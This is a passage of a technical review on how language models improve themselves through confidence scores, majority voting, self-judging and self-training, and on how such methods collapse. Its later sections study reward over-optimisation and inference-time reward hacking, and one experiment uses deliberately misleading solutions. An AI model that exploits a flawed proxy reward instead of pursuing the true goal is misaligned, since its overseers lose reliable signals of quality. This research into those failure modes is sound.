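Total log-probability and log-probability per token can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a model can guess an answer in 5 tokens, each with probability 0.5, or work it out in 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The guess has the higher total log-probability (−3.5 versus −5.1), even though the model is much less certain of each token. Dividing by length reverses the ranking, with −0.05 per token for the worked solution and −0.69 for the guess.

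Length normalisation has the opposite weakness, because predictable text raises the average. If the 5-token guess continues with 95 tokens of repetition, each with probability 0.99, its average rises to −0.044 and it beats the worked solution. Huang, Block and colleagues still found that length normalisation generally gave larger gains than total log-probability.

How much choosing answers by the model's confidence helps depends heavily on the model and the task. The table shows Tomihari and Sato's results for ordinary sampling, with and without picking the answer with the highest log-probability per token out of four.

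| Model | Test | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of best of 4 | Rise in self-reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 50.8% | 68.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 41.0% | 57.8% | 0.22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 44.9% | 47.6% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | MATH500 | 47.0% | 47.4% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.0% | 38.4% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.6% | 37.8% | 0.54 |
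| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 54.9% | 56.1% | 0.32 |

On MATH500, Phi's answers had similar self-rewards, as did Tulu's, so selection could not raise the self-reward much. On HumanEval, selection raised the self-reward more than on MATH500 but accuracy less, for all three models. Log-probability per token therefore seems to be a weaker guide to correctness in code than in mathematics. However, the HumanEval gains are uncertain because the test has only 164 problems, and Phi's gain amounts to two of them.

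Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score based on all the next-token probabilities, including those of tokens the model did not write. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an answer of $H$ tokens, self-certainty is

$$-\frac{1}{HV}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over tokens to the model's next-token distribution. It is zero when the model gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.99 but samples "5", the log-probability falls sharply. Self-certainty at that position stays the same, because it doesn't depend on which token the model sampled. The error can affect self-certainty only by changing the model's distributions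 at later positions.

### Why majority voting can succeed where log-probability fails

Majority voting estimates the total probability of all responses that reach the same final answer. This matters when a model can reach the correct answer in many ways. Suppose the correct answer has a total probability of 0.5, divided evenly among 5,000 derivations. One wrong answer has a probability of 0.05, all on a single derivation, and the rest is spread thinly over other wrong answers. Each correct derivation has a probability of only 0.0001, so the wrong derivation is 500 times as likely as any one of them. With 50 samples, the probability of drawing the wrong derivation at least once is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, and selection by log-probability then returns it. In a majority vote, the correct answer gets about 25 votes and that wrong answer gets two or three.

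In effect, voting sharpens the distribution over final answers. With enough samples, it picks the correct answer if that answer has the largest total probability, even if each derivation of it is unlikely. If a wrong answer has the largest total, more votes make the error more likely. Voting needs many samples when the top two answers have similar probabilities. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.40 and the runner-up 0.35, it takes about 800 votes for the leader to beat the runner-up 95% of the time.

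Huang, Block and colleagues found that voting, like length normalisation, generally gave larger gains than total log-probability. But unlike self-certainty and log-probability, voting requires final answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. They left voting out for Game of 24, an additional task in which the model combines four numbers to make 24.

The 50 samples almost always included at least one correct answer. For the mathematics tasks, this suggests that a better scoring method could select correct answers much more often. For multiple-choice questions, it is little evidence of this, because 50 random guesses among four options would almost certainly include the right one.

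### The model as judge and the generation-verification gap

A developer can also prompt the model to grade its own answers. The model can then write out its reasoning before giving a score, which takes more computation than reading off probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this kind of grading helps. It defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers after weighting them by the model's scores, minus their accuracy before.

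If the judge gives answer $y$ a weight $w(y)$, then for a single prompt

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\,r^*]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(w, r^*)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]}.$$

As with the power distribution, the sign of the gap depends on a covariance, here between the judge's decision to keep an answer and the answer's correctness. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge keeps 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It keeps 78% of all answers, and 69% of those are correct, so the gap is 9 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points of possible improvement, which gives 23%. Without this adjustment, a model that is 99% accurate could never have a gap above one point.

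Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question at temperature 0.7 from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used only pretrained models, to avoid effects from later training. One judging method used the probability the model gave to "Correct" over "Incorrect". Two others asked the model for written reasoning, followed by a score from 1 to 10 in one method and a yes-or-no verdict in the other. A combined method kept only the answers that passed all three tests. The table shows some of the gaps for Qwen-2 models, in percentage points.

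| Model size (parameters) | Mathematics, probability of "Correct" | Mathematics, score from 1 to 10 | Mathematics, combined | Factual questions, probability of "Correct" | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.1 | below 1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

Larger models leave fewer mistakes to remove, so the gap in mathematics does not simply grow with model size. The relative gap does grow with pretraining compute, at least for some judging methods, such as the score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues suggest that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. When they used different models as generator and judge, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder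 to spot.

They conclude that small models can't improve themselves, since the gap was zero or negative for nearly all judging methods. The 0.5-billion-parameter model in the table is an exception, gaining 3.4 points when it judged answers by the probability of "Correct". But that method was unreliable elsewhere and failed for some medium-sized models that gained from written reasoning. Written scores had their own weakness, as every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. The methods often disagreed about individual answers, which helps explain why combining them usually worked better.

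Judging hardly helped with factual questions, even for the 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact draws on the same knowledge as recalling it, so judging doesn't help a model that hasn't learned the fact.

Sudoku is a different case, because checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. Even so, only the largest models gained from judging on 288 four-by-four puzzles. For the largest Qwen-2 model, accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. The model has to be able to do the checking, even when checking is easier in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models had seen a lot of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudoku grids, though they offered this explanation only after seeing the results. All their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size needed for a useful judge may have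 changed since.

### Coherence across questions as a rival explanation

All the self-rewards so far score the answers to one question at a time. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that self-improvement works by finding answers to many questions that fit together. They define the coherence of answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

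$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P\left(y_i \mid x_i, (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})\right).$$

Each term in the sum is the log-probability of an answer given the earlier questions and answers, which a program can supply in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Ideally, the sum equals the joint log-probability of the whole set, regardless of the order of the questions. A more coherent set takes fewer bits to encode.

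Their example uses two questions about which sauce someone puts on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.30. The other four possibilities pair mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries, and each has a probability of 0.175. For each food taken separately, mayonnaise therefore has a probability of 0.30 and each alternative has 0.35. At $\alpha = 4$, sharpening each question separately lowers the probability of mayonnaise to 0.21, while sharpening the two answers together raises the probability of mayonnaise on both to 0.68. This resembles the earlier difference between sharpening each token and sharpening the whole answer, but here the larger unit is a set of answers.

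The two accounts agree when the questions are unrelated. The joint probability is then a product of separate probabilities, so the most coherent set consists of the likeliest answer to each question. They make different predictions when the questions bear on each other:

- **Correcting an unlikely answer.** Coherence can recover a correct answer that is not the model's likeliest, provided it fits the answers to related questions. Sharpening by log-probability would move away from it.
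- **The effect of other questions.** In the coherence account, changing the accompanying questions can change the selected answer. Best-of-N selection on a single question doesn't depend on them.
- **The kind of failure.** Sharpening fails when a wrong answer has the highest self-reward on a particular question. Coherence fails when a set of wrong answers fits together better than the correct ones.

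An experiment with deceptive solutions comes closest to separating the accounts. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, then scored them with a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B. The misleading solutions had higher log-probabilities when scored separately, so selection by log-probability would have favoured them. The honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much each group's joint log-probability exceeded the sum of the separate ones. But this measure is only one part of coherence, which also includes the separate log-probabilities that favoured the misleading solutions. The scores were also not self-rewards, because a different model wrote the solutions.

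Qiu and colleagues also used coherence to improve answers to GSM8K questions. They started with 100 questions answered by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 40 rounds, they put a random quarter of the questions and their current answers in the prompt and had the model answer the rest again. Accuracy on these questions rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, averaged over 100 runs, and accuracy on separate test questions rose from about 30% to 40%. These gains do not clearly favour the coherence account, because GSM8K questions are largely unrelated and worked examples in a prompt can help a model in other ways, such as by showing the expected format. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with a different prompt.

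Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that making a model's answers more coherent with one another can spread a style rather than the truth. They repeatedly revised Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions, conditioning each revision on the model's other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis in spiritual language. Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect especially clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results. Sharpening the answers to each question separately could not produce this effect, because the emotional questions would not influence the scientific answers.

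Qiu and colleagues require that, for coherence to improve accuracy, the true set of answers be more coherent under the pretrained model than a typical set of answers sampled from that model. They prove that the prior closest to the true distribution of answers gives the best lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior. They caution that this does not make coherence the best method in practice.

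*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) uses "coherence" in the narrower sense that a model gives the same distribution of answers to different wordings of a question. Its method replaces the base model with the closest coherent model. If the ideal model is also coherent, the replacement is at least as close to the ideal as the base model was. This method removes inconsistency from the model, whereas majority voting averages over inconsistent answers each time someone asks a question. Unlike sharpening, it leaves a model unchanged if its answers are uncertain but have the same distribution for every wording.

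A model can get closer to the ideal without giving more correct answers. Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.2 under another. If squared distance measures closeness and both wordings are equally common, the closest consistent model gives it 0.4 under both. The sum of squared errors in that probability falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but the average accuracy of a single sample stays at 40%. Choosing the likelier answer, which was right for one wording, is now wrong for both.

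## What happens when the model is trained on its own judgement repeatedly

The training methods described so far mostly use the base model's judgement, which stays fixed. A developer can instead let the updated model judge the next round of answers, so the labels change with the model. The labels may improve as the model does, but the model may also reinforce its own mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning with the majority answer as the label

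Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and each step works as follows:

1. Draw 64 responses to a question from the current model and extract the final answer from each.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give each a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
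4. Update the model with GRPO, which makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. Use the updated model for the next step.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its score on GPQA's science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH500.

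The AIME result is surprising because only 37% of the initial majority answers were right. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. When the majority answer is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, and this model's wrong answers varied widely. But the 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. The model answered only about 13% of these questions correctly, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Also, whenever the majority answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong response.

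### The update rule

KL-regularised reinforcement learning multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises, as derived earlier. Here $r$ is 1 for responses that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has total probability $p$, its responses together get the weight $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ and the others keep $1-p$. Dividing by the sum gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

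Each full update therefore multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$, with a majority answer that starts at probability 0.40 and a second answer that starts at 0.30.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right, but falls from 30% to 3% if the second answer is right. The update is the same in both cases because its formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

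The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because in each update it is based on the distance from the current model rather than the base model. Three updates at $\beta = 1$ have the same effect as a single update at $\beta = 1/3$. If the penalty were always based on the distance from the base model, the majority answer would stay at 0.64.

### The convergence theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that the majority answer's probability $p$ approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update increases $p$. In the limit, the model always gives the initial majority answer, and the responses that reach it keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

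The theorem states that convergence is geometric with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, each update would then reduce the remaining probability $1-p$ to about 37% of its previous value. The proof in the appendix shows that this rate holds only for full updates. A real training step moves $p$ only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to $p'$. Once $p$ is close to 1, such a step multiplies $1-p$ by about

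$$1 - \eta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$ this factor is 0.94, so reducing $1-p$ tenfold takes about 35 updates instead of two or three. The proof also requires $\eta$ to stay above some fixed minimum, a stronger condition than the second assumption. If $p$ rose from 0.40 to 0.45 and each later increase were half the one before, $p$ would keep rising but never pass 0.5.

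He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. Their main experiments drew only eight responses per problem. An answer with a probability of 12% is missing from eight responses about 36% of the time, so the majority answer is less stable in those experiments. These experiments also had no KL penalty, so the formula gives the direction of training but not its speed.

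If the assumptions held for every question, training would end at the accuracy of the initial majority vote, but trained models can do better. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% by voting over 1,024 responses, and after training it scored 68.1% with single responses. He et al. give the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one Zuo et al. report for AMC, an easier competition, so the label is probably a mistake. On either test, the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. A theory that treats each question separately cannot explain this, but the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one can change its answers to others. This may also be why voting still improved PaLM's accuracy after it had trained on its own majority answers.

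### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority labels and once with true labels. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, majority labels worked as well as true labels or slightly better. Accuracy with majority labels then fell, even though a growing share of responses agreed with the majority.

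Training eventually collapsed under nearly every tested setting of temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem. Drawing more responses makes each vote more reliable, but it also made training collapse sooner. With 32 responses per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it remained stable for one full pass through the data. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

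He et al. call collapse inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their results. In their run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout. The model might have collapsed later, but the experiment doesn't show that.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base model ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Its reward was close to the maximum because the responses nearly always agreed. The proposed remedy leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so that the reward cannot directly make a popular answer more likely.

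### How the failure depends on the reward

Other self-rewards fail in different ways. He and colleagues compared five on the same model and data, tuning the settings for each one separately.

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest. Self-certainty was also the least sensitive to the training settings, but it improved accuracy less.
- **Very short answers.** When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model learned to write too little.
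- **Repetition.** Two rewards average the model's certainty over tokens. One uses the log-probability of each token written, and the other uses the entropy of each next-token distribution. Both led the model to pad its responses with repeated text.

The last two failures are the length biases described earlier. In best-of-N sampling, these biases can only affect which of the base model's responses is selected, whereas repeated training changes what the model writes.

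To see how training affects the model's answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained it separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, for 100 passes. The reward was log-probability per token, not a majority vote. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already gave.

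They also trained the model on six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems, which it had not trained on, still went from wrong to right. Direct training had corrected the same two problems, so the model's confidence was already a good guide on them. The result shows that sharpening can carry over between problems, but not how often this helps.

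### Why many problems can collapse to one answer

Different problems usually have different majority answers, so sharpening the answers to each problem separately would not make a model answer "1" to everything. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this collapse to parameters that affect all answers in the same way, such as a general preference for a certain number.

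In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. With learning rate $\eta$, training on majority labels changes the log-odds on average at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

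Here $F$ is the push toward whichever answer is currently more likely, and $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem toward its own majority answer. It weakens as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every problem in the same direction and does not weaken, because all the problems contribute to $v$.

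If half of the problems favour each answer, the pushes cancel and the second term is zero. Random sampling soon creates a small imbalance, which grows while the model is still undecided on most problems. For a vote among three responses, "undecided" means that the leading answer has a probability below about 0.79. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse begins above a critical number of problems,

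$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and leading answers at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. When the model started outside the undecided range on every problem, it never collapsed.

Ding also trained a small transformer to say which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. When the design of the network removed the shared effect, no run collapsed. Adding the effect back made the runs collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this network. The theory was worse at predicting which runs would fail. In one set-up, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though the estimated risk, based on the initial network, was almost zero. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer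 to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test the theory on a large language model.

### Small datasets and test-time training

The theory fits an earlier finding by He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and failed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. They attribute this to a small set changing the model less overall. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.057 nats with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

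Training a model on a small set of problems with wrong labels can still raise its accuracy on other tests. He et al. chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority labels was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. Correct labels can't explain this improvement, but the model may have become more consistent in general, or learned a format that made its answers easier to score.

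Small sets make test-time training fairly safe in this sense. When the same team trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose. But on any question in the set where the majority answer is wrong, the update rule should push agreement toward 100% and accuracy toward zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer that gains votes from round to round, and corrects this by checking the votes with an outside tool.

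### Removing wrong labels or buying true ones

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse by training three Qwen3 models on majority labels, leaving out every problem whose majority label was wrong. Training became stable, which is strong evidence that wrong labels are the main cause. However, a developer can't use this method without already knowing the true answers.

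The practical version obtains true labels for 20% of the problems. One small classifier predicts whether a majority label is right. A second estimates how much the true label would change the update if the majority label is wrong. The program keeps the majority labels that look most reliable, requests true labels where they would change the update most, and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests.

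| Model | Before training | Majority labels | 20% true labels, chosen at random | 20% true labels, chosen by classifiers | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

The classifiers close 71% of the gap between majority labels and all true labels for the smallest model, 55% for the middle one and 88% for the largest. Randomly chosen labels barely help. But the random method also keeps training on majority labels for the other 80% of problems, so the two methods differ in more than which true labels they obtain. Even choosing labels with the true answers known worked less well than the classifiers when the remaining majority labels stayed in, reaching 35.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Dropping doubtful labels therefore seems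 to matter as much as obtaining the right ones.

Wang and colleagues try to pick the best checkpoint from each run, so the majority-label column presumably shows accuracy before the collapse. A developer without true labels would not know when to stop training.

A more reliable form of self-judgement may also help. He et al. trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had the models check their own solutions. The share of correct rewards dipped after about 200 steps and then recovered, while true accuracy kept rising. They count this as an external reward, but the model was still the judge. Self-checking probably worked because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

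### Collapse as a test of the base model

He and colleagues also use the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with true labels. They define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards are correct. This happens when nearly all responses agree on wrong answers and so get a reward of 1 when they should get 0.

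Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, trained on their own judgement with settings that speed up collapse, collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained on true labels. The number of steps before collapse predicted those gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The seven runs to collapse totalled 662 steps and used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven models on true labels used 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many.

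The correlation is based on only seven models, and their step counts fall into two groups (14 to 22 and 112 to 195), so it could mostly reflect a difference between those groups. One pair of models also doesn't fit the correlation. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base took longer to collapse than Qwen3-4B-Base, but Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true labels (14 points compared with 8).

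Checking whether a reward is correct requires the true answer, although He and colleagues present the measure as needing no true labels. A developer without labels would need a substitute, such as the step at which nearly all responses agree.

### The plateau and the gap to true labels

Repeated self-training can also stall without collapsing. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. They trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

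Their method has the model judge its own answers instead of taking a majority vote. The model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each answer 16 times. The program labels an answer correct or wrong only if enough of the verdicts agree, and discards the other answers. It then uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the answers judged correct. In a second version, the model criticises and revises an answer, and the program trains it on pairs of original and revised answers where the verdict changed from wrong to correct. The table shows accuracy after one round of training, in percent.

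| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Self-judged | Self-judged with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With revision, the largest model gained 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 using true labels. The middle model gained 11.2, compared with 15.6, and the smallest gained nothing. The self-judged column reports each model's result at the best of four agreement thresholds, but a developer would need true labels to identify that threshold. The smallest model got worse at the other three.

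The quality of the judge explains much of the difference between the two smaller models. In a test with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the smallest model accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 correct and 21 wrong answers before training, and 31 correct and 9 wrong after one round.

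Although the judge had improved, further rounds added less and less. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. When Qi and colleagues used true labels for the second round instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, three self-judged rounds raised accuracy from 10.3% to 19.7%, while one self-judged round followed by one with true labels raised it to 30.2%. Moving from easier to harder training puzzles did not remove the gap. Accuracy was 44.8% when the model judged both stages and 53.3% when the second stage used true labels.

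These runs had at most three rounds, and the training data stayed fixed within each round, so they don't show whether the method would eventually collapse. The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 examples from a broader set of reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter model rose only from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500. Many of those questions have no short answer to check, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the model's judgements did not reliably separate sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones.

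## Why drawing more samples can make answers worse

Repeated training on a model's own judgement can reduce its accuracy, but drawing more samples from a fixed model can also make its answers worse. This happens in best-of-N sampling when the score is an imperfect proxy for the true reward. As N grows, the proxy reward of the selected answers keeps rising, while their true reward can rise at first and then fall, a decline known as over-optimisation.

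### How selection finds the proxy's mistakes

An answer can get the highest of N scores because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of bidders.

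Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. With 4 samples, the selected answer has a true reward 0.73 above the mean on average, and the proxy overrates it by another 0.73. With 64 samples, both numbers rise to 1.66, so the selected answer still improves even though the proxy overrates it more.

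Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in true reward. A fall requires errors that are more common among the highest scores than elsewhere. Suppose a model's answers to a question are of three kinds:

- 10% are correct, and the proxy scores them 0.9.
- 1% are wrong in a way that the proxy mistakes for excellence, and it scores them 1.
- 89% are wrong, and the proxy scores them 0.

Best-of-N returns an overrated answer whenever it draws one. It returns a correct answer if it draws at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which happens with probability $0.99^N - 0.89^N$.

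| Samples | Returns a correct answer | Returns an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 4% |
| 23 | 73% | 21% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

Accuracy peaks at 23 samples. Before that, another sample helps mainly by making the batch more likely to contain a correct answer. After that, nearly every batch already contains one, and another sample mostly adds a chance of drawing an overrated answer.

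If the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as it does here, then it either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for every true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. For example, suppose one answer in a million is correct and scores higher than even the overrated ones. Accuracy then rises to 73%, falls to about 0.1% at 1,000 samples, and climbs to nearly 100% at 10 million. Few developers would see the second rise, so a single peak is still a reasonable working assumption.

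### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with each proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

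For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for N up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The gain falls slowly as $N$ increases past the peak, because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only as $\log N$. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would not disappear until 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

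Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants mainly to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy lowers $\alpha$, because some answers are selected only because noise raised their scores. They expect $\beta$ to come mostly from selecting answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, because this was true in that data. Strong selection for length then produces answers that are far too long.

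Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data generally helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the base model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from selection but hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also over-optimised, but it moved much further from the base model to reach the same reward, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't be used to judge what is safe for the other.

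The gold model is a weak point in this experiment. It and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. The measurements also don't capture any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also described these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. So over-optimisation doesn't require an explicit proxy score.

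*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. As the number of comparisons $m$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain in gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log m}$, which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold range.

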